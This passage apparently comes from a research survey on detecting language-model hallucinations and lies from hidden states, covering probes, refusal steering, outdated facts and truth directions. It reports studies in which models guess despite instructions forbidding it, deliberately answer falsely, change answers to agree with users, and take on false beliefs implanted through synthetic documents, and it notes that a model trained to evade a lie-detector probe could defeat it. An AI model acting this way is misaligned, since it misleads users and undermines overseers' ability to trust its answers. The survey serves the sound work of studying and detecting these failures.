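The share of errors that are associated hallucinations is more informative, although it depends on the threshold. For LLaMA it was 16% overall, but it rose from about 1% for the least-viewed people to 29% for the most-viewed. A test set full of obscure people will therefore make a recall detector look better than it would be on the people users are more likely to ask about.

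The researchers also trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations, close to the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for that group to only 33%.

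The experiments test two modest-sized models on short completions about people. Nobody appears to have run the divergence maps, the ICR Probe or HIDE on the same split.

### Refusal and correctness in small models

On the 784 questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adding Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state to the prompt improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less. Predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up improved more, by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. This fits the paper's interpretation that refusal is determined by the model, while correctness also depends on the world.

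Interventions on Qwen support this. Pushing the hidden state along the refusal direction made 97% of previously wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase, though only 30% ended up as refusals. Pushing it the opposite way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. These pushes change whether the model attempts an answer but don't supply missing facts. A similar push along the direction for correctness had no comparable effect. The groups of wrong answers, refusals and correct answers had only 30 questions each.

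The 3-point figure doesn't apply to every model. On two standard sets of trivia questions, the hidden state of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on the first set. Refusals don't explain it either, because Llama still gained 20.8 and 17.7 points when they were excluded. When applied to a different dataset, Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label.

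The paper's proposed reason is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. The study can't separate the effect of this training from other differences between the two model families, but such training could plausibly give a model a signal about its own errors.

### Six kinds of answer

The table shows the expected readings for three kinds of measure. "Recall detectors" are probes, divergence maps and similar methods that respond to whether the model is retrieving something it learned.

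| Answer | True? | Layer-wise usable information | Recall detectors | Output uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, because the fact is unknown | Usually not | Zero without a passage | Suspicious | High |
| Popular misconception | No | Zero without a passage | Sound | Low |
| Outdated fact | No longer | Zero without a passage | Sound | Low |
| Correct guess | Yes | Zero without a passage | Suspicious | High |
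| Faithful summary of a false source | No | High | Sound | Low |
| Deliberate falsehood | No | Same as for an honest answer | Unclear | Varies |

Mutual information between layers has no column in the table because it gives no value for a single answer. HIDE's published scores mostly follow the number of tokens, so HIDE should give similar scores to true and false answers of equal length. Researchers have tested only some of the other predictions.

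Unknown facts are the best case for these methods, and the unassociated hallucinations of Cheang and colleagues are a direct test. Even here, the best probe scores 0.93, compared with 0.87 for Wikipedia page views, which use no information from the model. Missing knowledge also isn't the only cause of error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes hallucinate with high certainty despite knowing the answer, and *HACK* (2025) treats such errors as a separate category.

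**Popular misconceptions** should look like sound recall if the training text mostly repeats them. But *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) points out that models probably also encounter text that debunks myths, such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained. A model could then learn both the claim and that it is considered false. The associated hallucinations are only a rough test, because mixing up someone's relatives is not a widely shared belief. TruthfulQA tests misconceptions more directly, but the *PARALLAX* results on it provide little evidence either way, because a baseline that only compared words did about as well as the trained probes.

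**Outdated facts** are a version of the two-worlds case in which the world changes over time. If a company's chief executive resigns after the model's training ends, the same hidden states now go with a false answer. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers can be detected in six models, using 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Methods designed to detect errors or uncertainty had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. SAPLMA, the probe that did well in several of the earlier comparisons, scored 0.55.

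A linear probe trained to recognize outdated facts reached 0.80 to 0.93. The facts changed after the model was trained, so the probe must have predicted the changes. For example, if a football club usually replaces its coach every two years and the last one the model learned about had already served three, the answer is probably out of date. A formula based only on how often each post had changed hands scored 0.71, while the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions. For posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the formula was at chance and the probe still reached 0.78. The probe therefore picks up more than the rate of turnover, but it only estimates the risk that an answer is outdated, and it would have given the same score if the coach had stayed on.

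Elbadry and colleagues simulated looking up the 20% of answers that each method scored highest. This caught 63% of the outdated answers with the probe, 49% with the formula and 29% with a probe trained on correctness.

Correct guesses create the opposite error, because a measure of recall should flag them even though they are true. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026), Qwen3-32B had to pick a candidate from a table with one missing entry. Each prompt came with two possible hidden values for that entry, one that made a given choice correct and one that made it wrong. The model could look up the entry, and its instructions forbade guessing. In 21 of 64 cases it answered without checking, and 11 of those answers were right by accident. Bronder didn't examine hidden states, but they couldn't have revealed whether a guess was correct, because the same prompt produces the same states whichever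 value is hidden.

The wording of an answer usually doesn't reveal whether the model guessed. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that answered questions with a missing referent were wrong 52% of the time, and only 5.7% of the answers mentioned an assumption or the missing context. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If that is right, we should expect current models to guess. A detector that flags a correct guess is marked wrong when it is tested on whether answers are true, but many users would want the warning.

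A faithful summary of a false source should pass any test of whether the source supports it. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B and separated supported from unsupported passages in news summaries with an F1 of 0.98. Despite the title, the labels record whether the source supports a passage, not whether the passage is true. Nobody appears to have repeated such a test with falsified articles.

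The closest evidence comes from *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that argued for a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements then mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. The model often abandoned these claims when another model argued against them, so the probes were responding to something less durable than a settled belief.

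Hidden states might reveal the truth better than the output in one case, when a model deliberately gives a false answer despite knowing the right one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, showed models a question with its answer options and took the hidden state at the end of each option. The recognition direction is the average difference between the hidden states for the correct option and the wrong ones, computed on questions the model can answer. When eight models were told to answer contrary to what they knew, the option furthest along this direction was correct 70% to 87% of the time. For questions they couldn't answer, the figure was 28% to 40%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

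After procedures that remove knowledge from a model, recognition fell to the level for unknown questions, so the method can help distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that has lost it. But the method recovers what the model learned, so it would still choose Leeds for Ada Marsh in both worlds. Dingeto also accepts that a model trained to evade the test could defeat it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that adopting a persona only partly shifts the internal representation of truth, which makes role-play a less clear case.

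### Directions for truth

The best evidence that truth can be read from hidden states comes from linear directions that separate true statements from false ones. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that such directions transfer between different topics. A probe trained on statements about cities, such as which country Paris is in, also worked on negated statements about Spanish translations, with an accuracy of 0.96 for one Llama-2 model and 0.99 for a larger one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording could explain this result. A classifier given only the words scored 0.50, so wording alone does not explain the probes' accuracy.

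*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. The separation was almost perfect when the prompt asked the model to judge the statements. Familiarity with particular names seems unlikely to explain this result.

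*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a model would learn such a direction. It observes that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A document that already contains two false claims is more likely to contain a third, so marking claims as true or false helps a model predict what comes next. During training, the paper's one-layer model first memorized individual facts and only later developed a linear separation between true and false.

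The directions may be less general than these results suggest. Poulis and colleagues found that early-layer probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified almost every negated statement, while middle-layer probes did not have this problem. Harder statements caused problems at any depth. A probe trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

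In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on the five kinds of truth also failed to transfer to cases where a model changed its answer to agree with a user, scoring about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a shared direction exists. But finding it required labelled examples of this kind of lie, and there would be none for a new kind. Steering the model along the shared direction made its answers slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction when it answers.

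A stronger reply is that the training text and the facts agree on nearly all of these statements. A direction for "what reliable text contains" would therefore pass every such test, and the co-occurrence explanation predicts such a direction. Distinguishing it from a direction for truth requires testing false claims that the training text supports.

Slocum and colleagues created such claims by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Standard truth probes then mostly classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Unlike in the two worlds, the original training text could still contradict the claim, and a detector could look for that conflict. The team therefore ran a stricter test on a smaller model, training probes on 59 true and false claims, either implanted or ordinary, and testing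 them on the one left out. These probes caught most of the false claims, possibly in part because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. They missed three of the five false events dated before the model's training cutoff and all of those dated after it, which nothing in its original training contradicted.
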